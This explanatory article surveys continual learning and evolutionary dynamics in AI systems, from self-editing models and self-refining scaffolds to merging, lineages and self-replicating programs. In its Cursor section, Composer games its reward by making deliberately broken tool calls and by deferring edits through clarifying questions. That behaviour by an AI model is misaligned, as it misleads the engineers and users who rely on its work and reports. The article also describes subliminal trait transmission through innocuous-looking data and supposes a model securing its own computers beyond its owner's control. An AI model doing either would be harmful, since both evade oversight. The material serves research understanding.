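Continual backpropagation resets about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of one in 100,000. The researchers tried it on an 18-layer network that learned to recognise 100 classes of image, adding five at a time. Under ordinary training, the final network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes. Continual backpropagation eliminated this deficit.

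Simpler measures also helped, including a penalty that keeps the weights small, while the popular update rule Adam made plasticity loss worse. The K2 Team used AdamW, which combines a version of Adam with weight shrinking, so these results don't show how it would perform over a very long run. Dohare and colleagues lacked the resources for a systematic study of large language models, and they note that plasticity loss may not occur when the number of tasks is small. A language model updated a few times a year might therefore never experience it.

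Dohare and colleagues describe their method as a form of variation and selection among units. The population has variation and selective removal, but it lacks the heredity that Darwinian evolution requires, because each new unit gets random weights instead of copying a successful one.

### Storing what was learned in the weights

Test-time training changes a model's weights for a single problem. Given a puzzle with a few solved examples, a program can make more examples by rotating and flipping them, train the model on these, and then ask it for the answer. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as temporary, and in this form it lasts no longer than the model's context. The paper's own method, SEAL, makes the change persist and has the model write its own training material.

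When given a passage of text, a SEAL model writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications, and updates its weights by fine-tuning on the self-edit. Before it can do this well, the model learns to write useful self-edits through reinforcement learning. During this training, it writes several for each passage, and a program trains a separate copy of the model on each. The copies then answer questions about the passage without seeing it, and the original model learns to write more self-edits like the one that helped most.

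Zweiger and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly without access to the passage, after learning either one passage or 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
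| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing, so a system that fine-tuned itself on everything it read would probably learn little. SEAL did better, but checking a single self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds because it meant training and testing a copy of the model. Every passage in the reinforcement learning phase also needed its own set of questions. When the researchers supplied passages one after another and updated the model after each, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. They had added nothing to prevent this, and the model did get through several updates without collapsing.

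SEAL updates a model through adapters. The usual kind, LoRA, leaves a large matrix of weights unchanged and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a correction built from a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A developer can store the correction in a separate file, remove it to recover the original model, or make a different one for each customer. This protects the original weights, but later updates to the same adapter can still overwrite earlier ones.

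### Storing what was learned in the scaffold

An agent can also keep lessons as text or code outside the model, in its scaffold. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold updates as typically faster and easier to reverse than weight updates, but less stable.

Continual Harness, the system that Rana and Singh cite in their letter, grew out of a project in which Gemini models played Pokémon games on a livestream. People watched and rewrote the scaffold, or harness, when the agent got stuck. With this help, the agent finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 and two more games by November. In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then replaced the human editors with a program.

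The agent starts with a picture of the screen, a text map of the visible area, eight buttons and a generic prompt. At regular intervals the same model takes on a second role, the Refiner, and goes through the recent record of play for signs of failure, such as walking in circles or calling a tool incorrectly. It makes four passes over the scaffold:

- It rewrites the prompt to address the failures.
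- It creates, edits or deletes sub-agents, which are specialised helpers for jobs such as battles.
- It turns successful sequences of actions into reusable skills and repairs skills whose code has crashed.
- It adds missing facts to the memory and updates old ones.

Play then continues from the same point. Earlier methods for improving prompts ran a task to the end, made changes and started again, so they could not be used where restarting is impossible.

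The benefit of Continual Harness depended heavily on the model. With Gemini Pro, the strongest of the three, the median run reached all 31 tracked milestones in Pokémon Emerald and cost $130. With only the basic interface, Pro reached 98% of them for $215. Results with the cheaper Flash model varied widely. Flash-Lite, the weakest, did worse with Continual Harness, reaching 3% to 13% of the milestones compared with 20% without it. A model apparently has to be fairly capable before it can use its own notes.

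Navigation gives a more direct measure of learning within a run. Karten and colleagues compared the best tenth of the agent's navigation skills with the shortest possible routes. Early in a run, these skills were nearly 50% worse, but the gap soon fell below 10% and stayed there. A scaffold built by experts still did better overall, especially in long battles and in places with a lot of dialogue. The study included only a few runs of each kind, and all the games belonged to one series, so the gains may differ in size on other tasks.

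An agent with a frozen model can still forget, because a rule it adds after one mistake may be wrong for a task it used to do well. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) therefore has the system evaluate each proposed change to the scaffold before committing it. After each task, ReHarness, the method in *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026), uses the result to revise the reflections it retrieved for that task. It outperformed other memory and prompt-improvement methods on three benchmarks, partly by correcting lessons that had become outdated or too general. *Prime Agent* (2026), which adopts Continual Harness, keeps a version history so that bad edits can be undone.

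Better notes cannot make up for everything a model lacks. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had a frozen model rewrite its own scaffold for several text-based games. Progress rose by 39.3 percentage points in BabyAI, where the agent follows simple instructions, and by 15 points in the dungeon tasks of MiniHack. It did not rise in the full game of NetHack, which was too hard for the model. Zhou also cites an evaluation in which automatic scaffold changes overfitted badly and sometimes did no better than using more computation on each task. Some of what looks like learning in these systems may therefore be extra search.

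A model's weights and scaffold can also change together. Karten and colleagues had Gemma-4, an open model, play Pokémon Red for 256 steps at a time inside a scaffold that kept revising itself. After each stretch, a stronger Gemini model corrected the weakest parts of the play, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma's weights on the corrections, and the game resumed where it had stopped. They plot five runs that advanced through the game, whereas the untrained model never got past its starting milestone. They selected these runs for having advanced, so the plot shows that the method can work but not how often.

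### What products do

Most frontier models are frozen at release, so they retain what they learn from use only in their notes. Anthropic took this further in May 2026, when it announced "dreaming" for its Managed Agents service (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This scheduled process goes through past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the memory for future work. Developers can let it update the memory automatically or review the changes first (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*).

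Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates the weights of its Tab model based on how programmers use it. Tab suggests edits as a programmer types and received more than 400 million requests a day in 2025, according to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025). Cursor releases a version of the model, records how programmers respond to its suggestions, and uses those responses for the next step of reinforcement learning. When Cursor described the system, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

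The company later applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after testing it for regressions. In a comparison of versions among real users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code.

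The model also adapted to flaws in the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the training.

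Cursor updates Composer's weights only after collecting billions of tokens of usage data, calculating an update and testing the result, so the model does not learn during a conversation. This is the usual retraining cycle, shortened from months to hours, and people still choose the reward and decide what to release.

### An assistant that rewrites its memory for a year

Suppose an assistant handles invoices for a small firm. Its model is frozen, but it has a memory that starts empty in January, and it rewrites that memory every night based on the day's work. In February it notes that one supplier writes dates in the American order. In June a tax rate changes, and it replaces the old figure. By December it has made thousands of edits and written a dozen small programs for routine jobs, and it resolves queries in a minute that took it an hour in January.

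The assistant may be able to keep adapting indefinitely, because a memory of 100,000 characters can hold more different texts than there are atoms in the observable universe, and suppliers and tax rates will keep changing. But its skill at any fixed job probably has a limit, since Zhou's results suggest that rewriting the scaffold cannot overcome the limits of the frozen model. For example, it could keep up with changes at a firm but never become able to do a tax lawyer's work.

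It has adapted all year, yet it has not evolved. Lewontin's conditions apply to populations, and this is one assistant with no offspring.

The assistant's December memory descends from its January memory through hundreds of intermediate versions, so the versions form a lineage. But every version has exactly one successor whatever it contains, so no version is fitter than another. Versions could differ in fitness if the assistant drafted a changed copy of its memory each night, tested it against the current one and kept the better of the two. The simplest evolutionary algorithms work this way, with one parent and one mutant at a time. *Harness Continual Learning* comes close to this by testing each change before committing it, so the boundary is less sharp for memories than for whole assistants.

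The notes in an assistant's memory might also evolve, since useful notes stay and useless ones disappear. But survival isn't enough for evolution, because a note that stays unchanged leaves no copies. If the assistant regularly made variants of its most useful notes and deleted the rest, the notes would evolve even though the assistant did not.

For assistants themselves to evolve, they would need to produce new assistants that start with their memories. The differences between those memories would have to persist in the copies, and some memories would have to lead to more copies than others because of what they contain. Applying Rana and Singh's five properties leads to a similar conclusion. The invoice assistant has notes that persist, a process that rewrites them, a user whose approval favours some over others, and perhaps a browser, but it does not create new instances. Rana and Singh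 propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of memories, prompts, tools and adapters, which would show when agents had started to create new instances.

Suppose a software company runs 100 of these assistants for different clients, and ten have written a note to check every total against the bank statement. As long as each client keeps its own assistant, the assistants learn separately and no evolution takes place. Now suppose that every January the company replaces all 100, starts each new assistant with the memory of an old one, and copies each memory with the note three times as often as each memory without it. Over four years, the share of assistants with the note rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90%, even if none of them learns anything more.

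Karten and colleagues carried out part of such a cycle. They started new runs with the scaffold from a successful run, so the new runs inherited what the agent had already learned. In Pokémon Red, the new runs that kept refining this scaffold reached each milestone in fewer button presses than runs that started from scratch. If the researchers had repeated the procedure, starting more new runs from the better scaffolds each time, the scaffolds would have evolved.

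## Heredity and variation in AI systems

An AI system can pass traits to another through its scaffold, weights, adapters, prompts or training data. These differ in how faithfully they are copied and how easily they change, and a lineage needs some faithful copying and some variation to improve.

### Heredity, variation and evolvability

Biologists often measure heredity, the resemblance of offspring to their parents, as the slope of a line fitted to the scores of parents and offspring. If parents that score 10 points above average have offspring that score 6 points above average, the slope is 0.6. A slope of 0 means no heredity.

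*Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) distinguishes variation, the current differences within a population, from variability, the propensity to vary. A hundred identical copies of a model have no variation, but they have high variability if small changes to their weights would alter what they do.

They define evolvability as the ability of random changes to produce an improvement at least some of the time.

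### From what is inherited to what a system does

Biologists call the inherited information the genotype and the resulting traits the phenotype. Draghi and Wagner (2008) define the genotype–phenotype map as the set of rules that relate genotypes to the range of phenotypes they can produce. For an AI agent, the genotype might be a file of weights or a prompt, and the phenotype is the agent's behaviour.

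Two early experiments in evolving computer programs show why a program's representation matters. In 1959 Friedberg mutated program code and selected the best results, but the mutations effectively randomised what the programs did, and the programs never adapted. In 1992 Koza succeeded by exchanging whole branches of a program's grammatical structure. In the formula (3 + x) × 2, for instance, replacing the branch 3 + x with x × x gives another valid formula, but replacing the closing bracket with a random character breaks it. Both researchers used variation and selection, but only Koza's representation let changes produce improvements reasonably often.

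Wagner and Altenberg identify two helpful properties of a genotype-phenotype map. The first is smoothness, which means that small changes to the genotype usually have small effects. Good variants then lie close to other good variants, so a population can improve step by step. The second is modularity, which means that a change to one function mostly leaves the others alone. If every gene affected every trait, almost any improvement to one trait would harm another. They give the example of a fruit-fly gene called *eyeless*. When researchers switched it on in the wings and legs, complete eyes grew there, with their parts correctly arranged.

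### Random changes to a language model

Blind mutation can improve a language model, even though its genotype consists of billions of weights and nobody knows what most of them do. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random numbers to every weight in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and counted how often the altered model did better on a task. They call the share of changes that raise the score by a given margin the solution density, which is in effect a measure of evolvability for that task. Solution density rose steadily with model size.

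A much smaller experiment suggests that this evolvability comes from training on varied data. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves, then looked for random changes to the networks that improved their continuation of a straight line. In an untrained network, small changes made hardly any difference. After training on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, random changes produced many different continuations, some close to the right one. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so changes could hardly improve it.

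Biologists still debate how genomes became evolvable. Ordinary training on a fixed dataset can apparently make neural networks evolvable, so a model could acquire considerable evolvability before any evolution takes place.

However, the map from weights to behaviour is far from modular. When Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes to models' weights on seven tasks, including arithmetic, programming and chemistry, the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, especially in larger models. Some of the gains came from better formatted answers rather than better reasoning. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar search with 300 random changes per model. The search found versions that did better on a test of school mathematics for 12 of 18 models, but it found no improved versions of any model for the three behaviours that depended on the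 narrowest ranges of weights.

### What an AI system can pass on

Müller and colleagues propose treating adapters, fine-tuned models and merges as genetic material, and Rana and Singh endorse the idea. The table adds other carriers and gives approximate figures for an example model with 7 billion weights.

| Carrier | Rough size | Copying fidelity | Cost of a variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 14 gigabytes | Exact, unless someone rounds the numbers to save space | A fine-tuning run, or almost nothing for random noise |
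| Adapter | Tens of megabytes | Exact, but useless without the right base model | A short fine-tuning run, often on one processor |
| Merged model | 14 gigabytes, or a recipe of a few kilobytes if the parents are available | Exact once made, but each parent's traits survive only in part | Arithmetic on existing weights, with no training |
| Prompt or memory | Kilobytes | Exact text, though another model may respond to it differently | One edit |
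| Scaffold code | Kilobytes to megabytes | Exact | One edit and a check that the code runs |
| Training data made by a parent | About a megabyte for 10,000 short examples, tens of terabytes for a large pretraining corpus | Partial and hard to predict | New data and a new training run |

Making a variant often takes fewer resources than testing it, which can require hundreds of test answers. Copying errors steadily produce mutations in organisms, but computers copy files almost perfectly, so a person or a program generally has to introduce changes to AI systems.

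### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data is the least faithful carrier in the table, but it can transmit traits that no reader would notice in it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
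2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student" model, which never sees the prompt about cats, trains on the remaining lists.
5. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student answers "cat" far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

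Nief and colleagues found that in open models, the transmission of preferences depends heavily on how the student trains. With LoRA adapters, transmission was strongest at an intermediate rank, which sets how thin the adapter's two matrices are. The best rank was 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for eagles, while a preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared when training could change all the weights.

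How often the student mentioned wolves also depended on its prompt. Before training, Qwen mentioned them in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's standard introductory prompt, on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, the student mentioned them in 50.4% of answers. This fell to 12.9% when researchers removed the prompt for the test. With a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, a student trained at rank 8 mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers.

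These results show that subliminal learning is an unreliable form of heredity. The evidence does not establish that it is purely an artifact of adapters, though. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not run the same checks on the models where the effect was most reliable. Even an unreliable channel makes lineages harder to trace, because a child model may have inherited a trait from its parent that inspecting the data does not reveal.

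### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores them, and moves the original towards the ones that did well. Researchers long assumed that this couldn't work for language models, because there were too many weights to search by random changes. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that it can. Each round of their method has four steps:

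1. Make 30 variants, each by adding a different set of random numbers, ε, to all the model's weights.
2. Have every variant attempt the task, and record its reward.
3. Convert each reward to a standard score, z, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Update the model: new weights = old weights + learning rate × (1/30) × (z₁ε₁ + … + z₃₀ε₃₀).

If variants with a higher value for a particular weight tend to earn higher rewards, the sum is positive for that weight and the update raises it. The program does not store the variants, because a random number generator produces the same noise whenever it is given the same starting number, or seed. With the parent and a single seed, the program can recreate a variant with billions of altered weights.

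Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The method raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning result. The lead was much smaller for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, 16.8% against 14.5%. Earlier evolution strategies had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights.

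*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), a later comparison, did not reproduce the large advantage. It puts the method within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with its group's average, and suggests that different settings or implementations may explain the discrepancy. According to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), researchers have linked the method's forgetting to larger updates that affect more of the weights. That would fit the lack of modularity in Gan and Isola's results, where a change that helped with one task often harmed another.

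Evolution strategies can still be useful where ordinary training is awkward, because they need only a final score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applies one to a reward that depends on two separate outputs, a model's answer to a question and its statement of whether it knows the answer.

This method is closer to learning than to evolution, despite its name. It adds a weighted average of the 30 variants' changes to one model and starts the next round from that model alone, so the variants leave no offspring of their own.

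### Merging models

Merging gives a model more than one parent. The simplest way is to average the weights:

merged weights = λ × first model + (1 − λ) × second model

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. This can work when both models are fine-tuned versions of the same base. More elaborate methods work with the changes that fine-tuning made. Suppose a certain weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in a version trained for mathematics and 0.9 in a version trained for Japanese. The changes are +0.4 and −0.1. Adding both would partly cancel them out, so a method called TIES chooses the dominant direction for each weight and ignores changes that go the other way. Another, DARE, discards some of the changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

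Researchers used to choose the proportions for merging models by intuition. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) used an evolutionary algorithm instead. A recipe specifies, for every layer, how much of each parent's changes to keep and how strongly to weight them. The algorithm builds and tests a merged model from each recipe in a set, then generates new recipes near the ones that scored well. The parents' weights stay the same, and only the recipe, a short list of numbers, evolves.

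Akiba and colleagues also tried leaving the layers intact and changing the route through them, so that a token might pass from one model's tenth layer to another's twelfth. With 64 layers to choose from and 60 steps, there are about 10¹⁰⁹ possible routes. Shuffled layers usually worked badly, so they kept the layers in order, repeated the whole sequence a set number of times, and used evolution to switch each layer on or off. With two repetitions, that leaves 2¹²⁸ possibilities, or about 3 × 10³⁸. In both cases, much of the work was finding a representation in which small changes were likely to produce a working model, as Wagner and Altenberg's account would predict.

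The evolutionary search produced a Japanese-language model with mathematical ability and 7 billion weights. It outperformed some earlier Japanese models with 70 billion weights on benchmark tests. The search itself required no gradient-based training, but the parent models had acquired their abilities through such training, so the search was recombining what they had already learned.

### Variation by design, and inheriting what was learned

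Mutation is blind when the chance of a change does not depend on whether it would help. A language model can propose changes that are much more likely to work. If the task is to speed up a sorting program, a blind mutation might replace a bracket with a letter, while a language model might suggest a faster sorting method. *Evolutionary, Neural, or LLM-Driven Heuristic Generation* describes several systems that use language models as an "intelligent variation operator" within an evolutionary search. Some of these systems evolve design ideas and write code only to test them.

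This partly solves Friedberg's problem. Source code works very poorly as a genotype when its letters are changed at random, but well when a human or AI programmer who understands what the code does makes the changes. Evolvability therefore depends on how changes are produced as well as on the representation.

Learned variation can also draw on a longer history. *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion‐Model Evolutionary Strategy* points out that ordinary evolutionary algorithms retain little beyond the current population. The paper instead uses diffusion models, networks that generate new samples from noise, which can train on solutions from earlier generations. However, a model that has learned what good solutions look like may rarely produce anything unfamiliar. Blind mutation doesn't share that bias, though most of its attempts fail.

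Lamarckian inheritance means passing on traits acquired during life. A copy of a fine-tuned model inherits the results of fine-tuning, unlike a blacksmith's children, who do not inherit the muscles their parent built up at the forge. Population-based training is Lamarckian because weaker networks copy the learned weights of stronger ones.

The Baldwin effect is easy to confuse with Lamarckian inheritance. In the Baldwin effect, as *Instrumental succession* explains it, a learned behaviour raises fitness, so genes that make the behaviour easier to learn become more common. Each generation still has to learn the behaviour, at least at first. The paper compares pretraining to both processes because habits of human communication become part of the model. The comparison is loose, since people are not parents from which the model is copied.

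A lineage can also acquire traits from other lineages. Bacteria acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria through horizontal gene transfer, and according to The Brighter Side, Müller and colleagues expect AI systems to do something similar with public code. Software transfers easily because a working tool can move between two agents with no common ancestor. Weights are harder to transfer because averaging them generally requires a shared base model, and an adapter fits only the model it was made for.

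### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public repository of AI models, and many of its entries list the model they were derived from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to reconstruct family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One tree starts with an IBM language model and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Some lines in other trees span nearly 40 generations.

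To measure resemblance, the researchers treated each model's metadata as its DNA, using the block of text that lists details such as licence, supported languages and task. They counted the terms in each block, gave rare terms more weight, and compared the resulting lists of numbers. The main analysis covered only fine-tuned models, each with a single parent.

Relatives resembled each other more than random pairs did, so these labels show heredity. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parents, which random mutation would not produce. If every child changed a random tenth of its parent's traits, it would share 90% of them with its parent and only about 81% with a sibling. The observed pattern is the reverse, which means that children tend to change in the same ways.

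Laufer and colleagues found four main trends:

- *Licences* changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, usually from restrictive or commercial terms to more permissive ones. Models under Google's Gemma licence, which requires anyone passing on a derivative to include its terms, often had children under licences without that requirement.
- *Languages* became fewer, with a strong drift towards English alone.
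- *Documentation* shrank. A child's description was about half as long as its parent's on average, and around 30% of derivative models had text that described itself as automatically generated.
- *Tasks* changed in 23% of pairs, broadly from basic processing of text or speech towards generation and then classification.

The study provides less evidence about heredity in behaviour because it did not examine the weights. For example, a developer can fine-tune a multilingual model on English text and list only English, even though the model still handles French. The records also omit some family connections because they include only those that developers declared.

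The trends also do not establish selection. Laufer and colleagues suggest that they reflect market pressures and developers' habits, which is plausible, but a trait can spread without any reproductive advantage. For example, if 100 models with a restrictive licence each have exactly one child, and 15 of the children switch to a permissive licence, permissive licences become more common even though every parent has the same number of offspring. Demonstrating selection would require showing that models with permissive licences have more descendants than otherwise similar models without them. Even then, the cause could be the developer's fame or the model's quality rather than the licence.

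### Networks that copy their own genome

On Hugging Face, a computer copies the files and people make the changes. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024) describes a system in which the networks do the copying and their copying errors are the mutations. Each network, called a SeRANN, has a genome of 100 ones and zeros. A separate decoder translates the genome into Python code that specifies the network's layers and training settings. The network starts with random weights and trains on two tasks, recognising handwritten digits and copying strings of ones and zeros. It then copies its own genome to produce offspring.

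Children inherit a network design but not their parents' learned weights, so each child has to learn everything again and inheritance is not Lamarckian. Shvartzman and Ram engineered the decoder that maps genomes to code. They trained it with random errors in the genome so that most small mutations would still give valid code, and then kept it fixed.

A setting in each genome determines how much of the training goes to recognising digits and how much to copying. Because this setting is heritable, the mutation rate can evolve. In a population of 1,000 networks, the rate fell from as many as seven errors per copy to 0.04 over 6,000 generations. Lethal mutations also became less common, which suggests that the population had moved to genomes that tolerated errors better.

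The two jobs conflicted most clearly in a mutant from generation 805, in which one mutation moved a layer from copying to digit recognition. The network's accuracy rose from 93% to 96%, but its copying errors rose from fewer than 0.02 to 5.5 per genome, and only 6% of its offspring had code that would run. One survivor carried six new mutations that together undid the change to the layer, and the error rate fell back below 0.02. Networks also made 2.3 times as many copying errors when Shvartzman and Ram showed them random images instead of digits.

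SeRANNs are tiny by modern standards, with at most 2 million weights each. They produce their own copies, but an outside program trains them, draws the next generation in proportion to accuracy at recognising digits, and keeps the population at 1,000.

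## Reproduction and competition among digital organisms and AI agents

Reproduction means making a new individual that can itself reproduce. A copy that leaves no copies of its own is a dead end, however well it works. AI systems can have offspring in several ways, which demand very different abilities:

- *People copy the system.* An operator starts a thousand more instances of a chatbot, or a developer publishes a fine-tuned version of a model. The model does not have to copy anything.
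- *The system copies itself with machinery that people provide.* Shvartzman and Ram's networks wrote out their own genomes, but an outside program built and trained the children.
- *The system copies itself and also secures what the copy needs to run.* It has to find a computer and keep access to it without help.

No organism is entirely self-sufficient. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that people need a mate and essential amino acids, while viruses depend on a host's whole metabolism. For AI, a practical question is who controls the resources a model needs but cannot supply itself. A company that owns the only computers able to run a model can end the model's lineage by switching them off. It could not do this to a model that found computers for itself.

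### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann considered how a machine could build another as complex as itself. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, whereas organisms can have descendants more complex than their ancestors. His solution, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe it in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, has four parts:

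- a constructor, which reads a description and builds whatever it describes from loose parts;
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order;
- a tape with a description of the constructor, copier and controller.

The controller first starts the copier, which duplicates the tape. It then starts the constructor, which follows the description on the tape to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches a tape to the new machine and releases it. Because the copier duplicates the tape, the tape doesn't have to describe itself. If it did, the description would have to contain another description, and so on without end.

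This double use of the tape also allows heritable change. Suppose the tape describes a gripper with three fingers. If an error on the tape changes "three" to "four", the constructor gives the child a fourth finger and the copier passes on the altered tape, so later descendants have four fingers too. If one of the parent's fingers breaks, the child still gets three, because the tape has not changed. An error in the description of the copier would probably make the child sterile. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to build proteins and copying it for their daughter cells.

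A file of weights corresponds to the tape alone. Zhang and colleagues note that copying a file seems trivial only because the operating system supplies the copier. Other software acts as the constructor by loading the weights and running the model.

### Competition with and without offspring

Competition is rivalry for a limited resource that affects how many offspring the rivals leave. If a computer's memory has room for only 100 programs, every new copy takes a place that another program could have had. With unlimited memory, programs that copy themselves slowly would become a smaller share of the population but would never have to disappear.

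By this definition, AlphaZero's games against itself were not evolutionary competition, because losing a game did not reduce a player's number of descendants. The same is true of many experiments with more players. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a hide-and-seek game in which hiders learned through reinforcement learning to use objects to evade seekers. It also describes Neural MMO, a game world where up to 128 agents learned to survive but no generation inherited anything from the previous one. Population-based training does include reproductive competition, because copies of the stronger networks replace the weaker ones.

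### Tierra and Avida

Von Neumann designed his self-reproducing machine as a pattern in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same simple rules. According to *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026), Christopher Langton later achieved self-reproduction with much simpler loops, and Nils Barricelli found that populations of simple interacting elements could produce replicators that nobody had designed. Tierra and Avida instead used ordinary-looking computer programs as organisms.

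In 1991, Tom Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer that he started with one handwritten program of 80 instructions. The program measured its own length, claimed a block of memory that size, copied itself there one instruction at a time and released the copy. Tierra gave each program processor time in turn, occasionally flipped random bits and deleted mostly older programs when memory filled up. The programs had no task. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that they competed for processor time and memory, and that some became parasites.

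Parasites arose because shorter programs take less time to copy. Some programs of 45 instructions had lost the copying routine and used a neighbour's instead. They could not reproduce alone, so they became rare when their hosts did. Hosts that resisted them then spread. Later, "hyper-parasites" exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine used the parasite's processor time to copy the hyper-parasite.

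Ray had not planned any of these strategies, but they all involved copying faster or exploiting another program's copying, since no other skill brought Tierra's programs memory or processor time. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) calls Tierra's dynamics "limited but interesting".

Programs in Avida also copy themselves, but they receive extra processor time for doing calculations, so skills other than copying are useful to them. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how a complex function evolves. The ancestral program could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. The hardest function in the experiment, EQU, compares two strings of ones and zeros and marks the positions where they agree.

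EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when programs also received processor time for eight simpler logic functions, but in none of 50 when they received it only for EQU. The simpler functions gave programs an advantage long before they could perform EQU, and their code provided parts that later mutations could reuse. But the researchers had chosen which functions to reward, so a population that could perform all nine could still become more efficient but would get no reward for a tenth function.

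### Replicators from random programs

Tierra and Avida both began with a working replicator, whereas Agüera y Arcas and colleagues began with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. They used BFF, a programming language in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These instructions move pointers, copy a byte, add or subtract one, or repeat a loop.

In each round, the simulation joins strings in random pairs, runs each pair as one program and separates them again. Instructions and data share the same string, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. The number of strings never changes, and a string reproduces only by replacing its partner's contents.

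Self-replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of 1,000 runs, and about as often without random mutation. To check whether the replicators were there from the start, the researchers stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 rounds. Replicators had taken over in only three, compared with 22% of runs that began with a handwritten replicator. The researchers concluded that most replicators arose because programs modified themselves and one another.

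Two years later, a follow-up from the same Google team gave a different explanation. The first study could detect replicators only after they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector for individual replicators and counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding one:

| Source of the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Interacting strings | 5 million |
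| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one other useful value added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction was therefore worse at finding replicators than random sampling from a sensible mixture of bytes. It was still necessary for replicators to take over, because random sampling gives them no way to spread. The better mixtures rely on a little human knowledge of the language, such as making half the bytes instructions.

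Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw one arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, and a variant of the language allowed a 25-byte one. A particular 25-byte string has about one chance in 10⁶⁰ of appearing at random, though other strings might also replicate. When the researchers inserted a replicator, it often took over.

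In some experiments on a two-dimensional grid, several kinds of replicator kept competing long after replicators had taken over. In a version with one long shared string, later replicators stayed broadly similar to earlier ones, and very short replicators hardly changed. As in Tierra, only copying brought any advantage.

### Agents that evolve without a reward

An organism in BFF is 64 bytes long, whereas Bejjani and colleagues gave each of theirs a neural network with 10,000 to 25,000 weights and put more than 60,000 organisms in one world. Aaron Walsman of Harvard's Kempner Institute, who led the study, says in the institute's own account that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation" (John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*).

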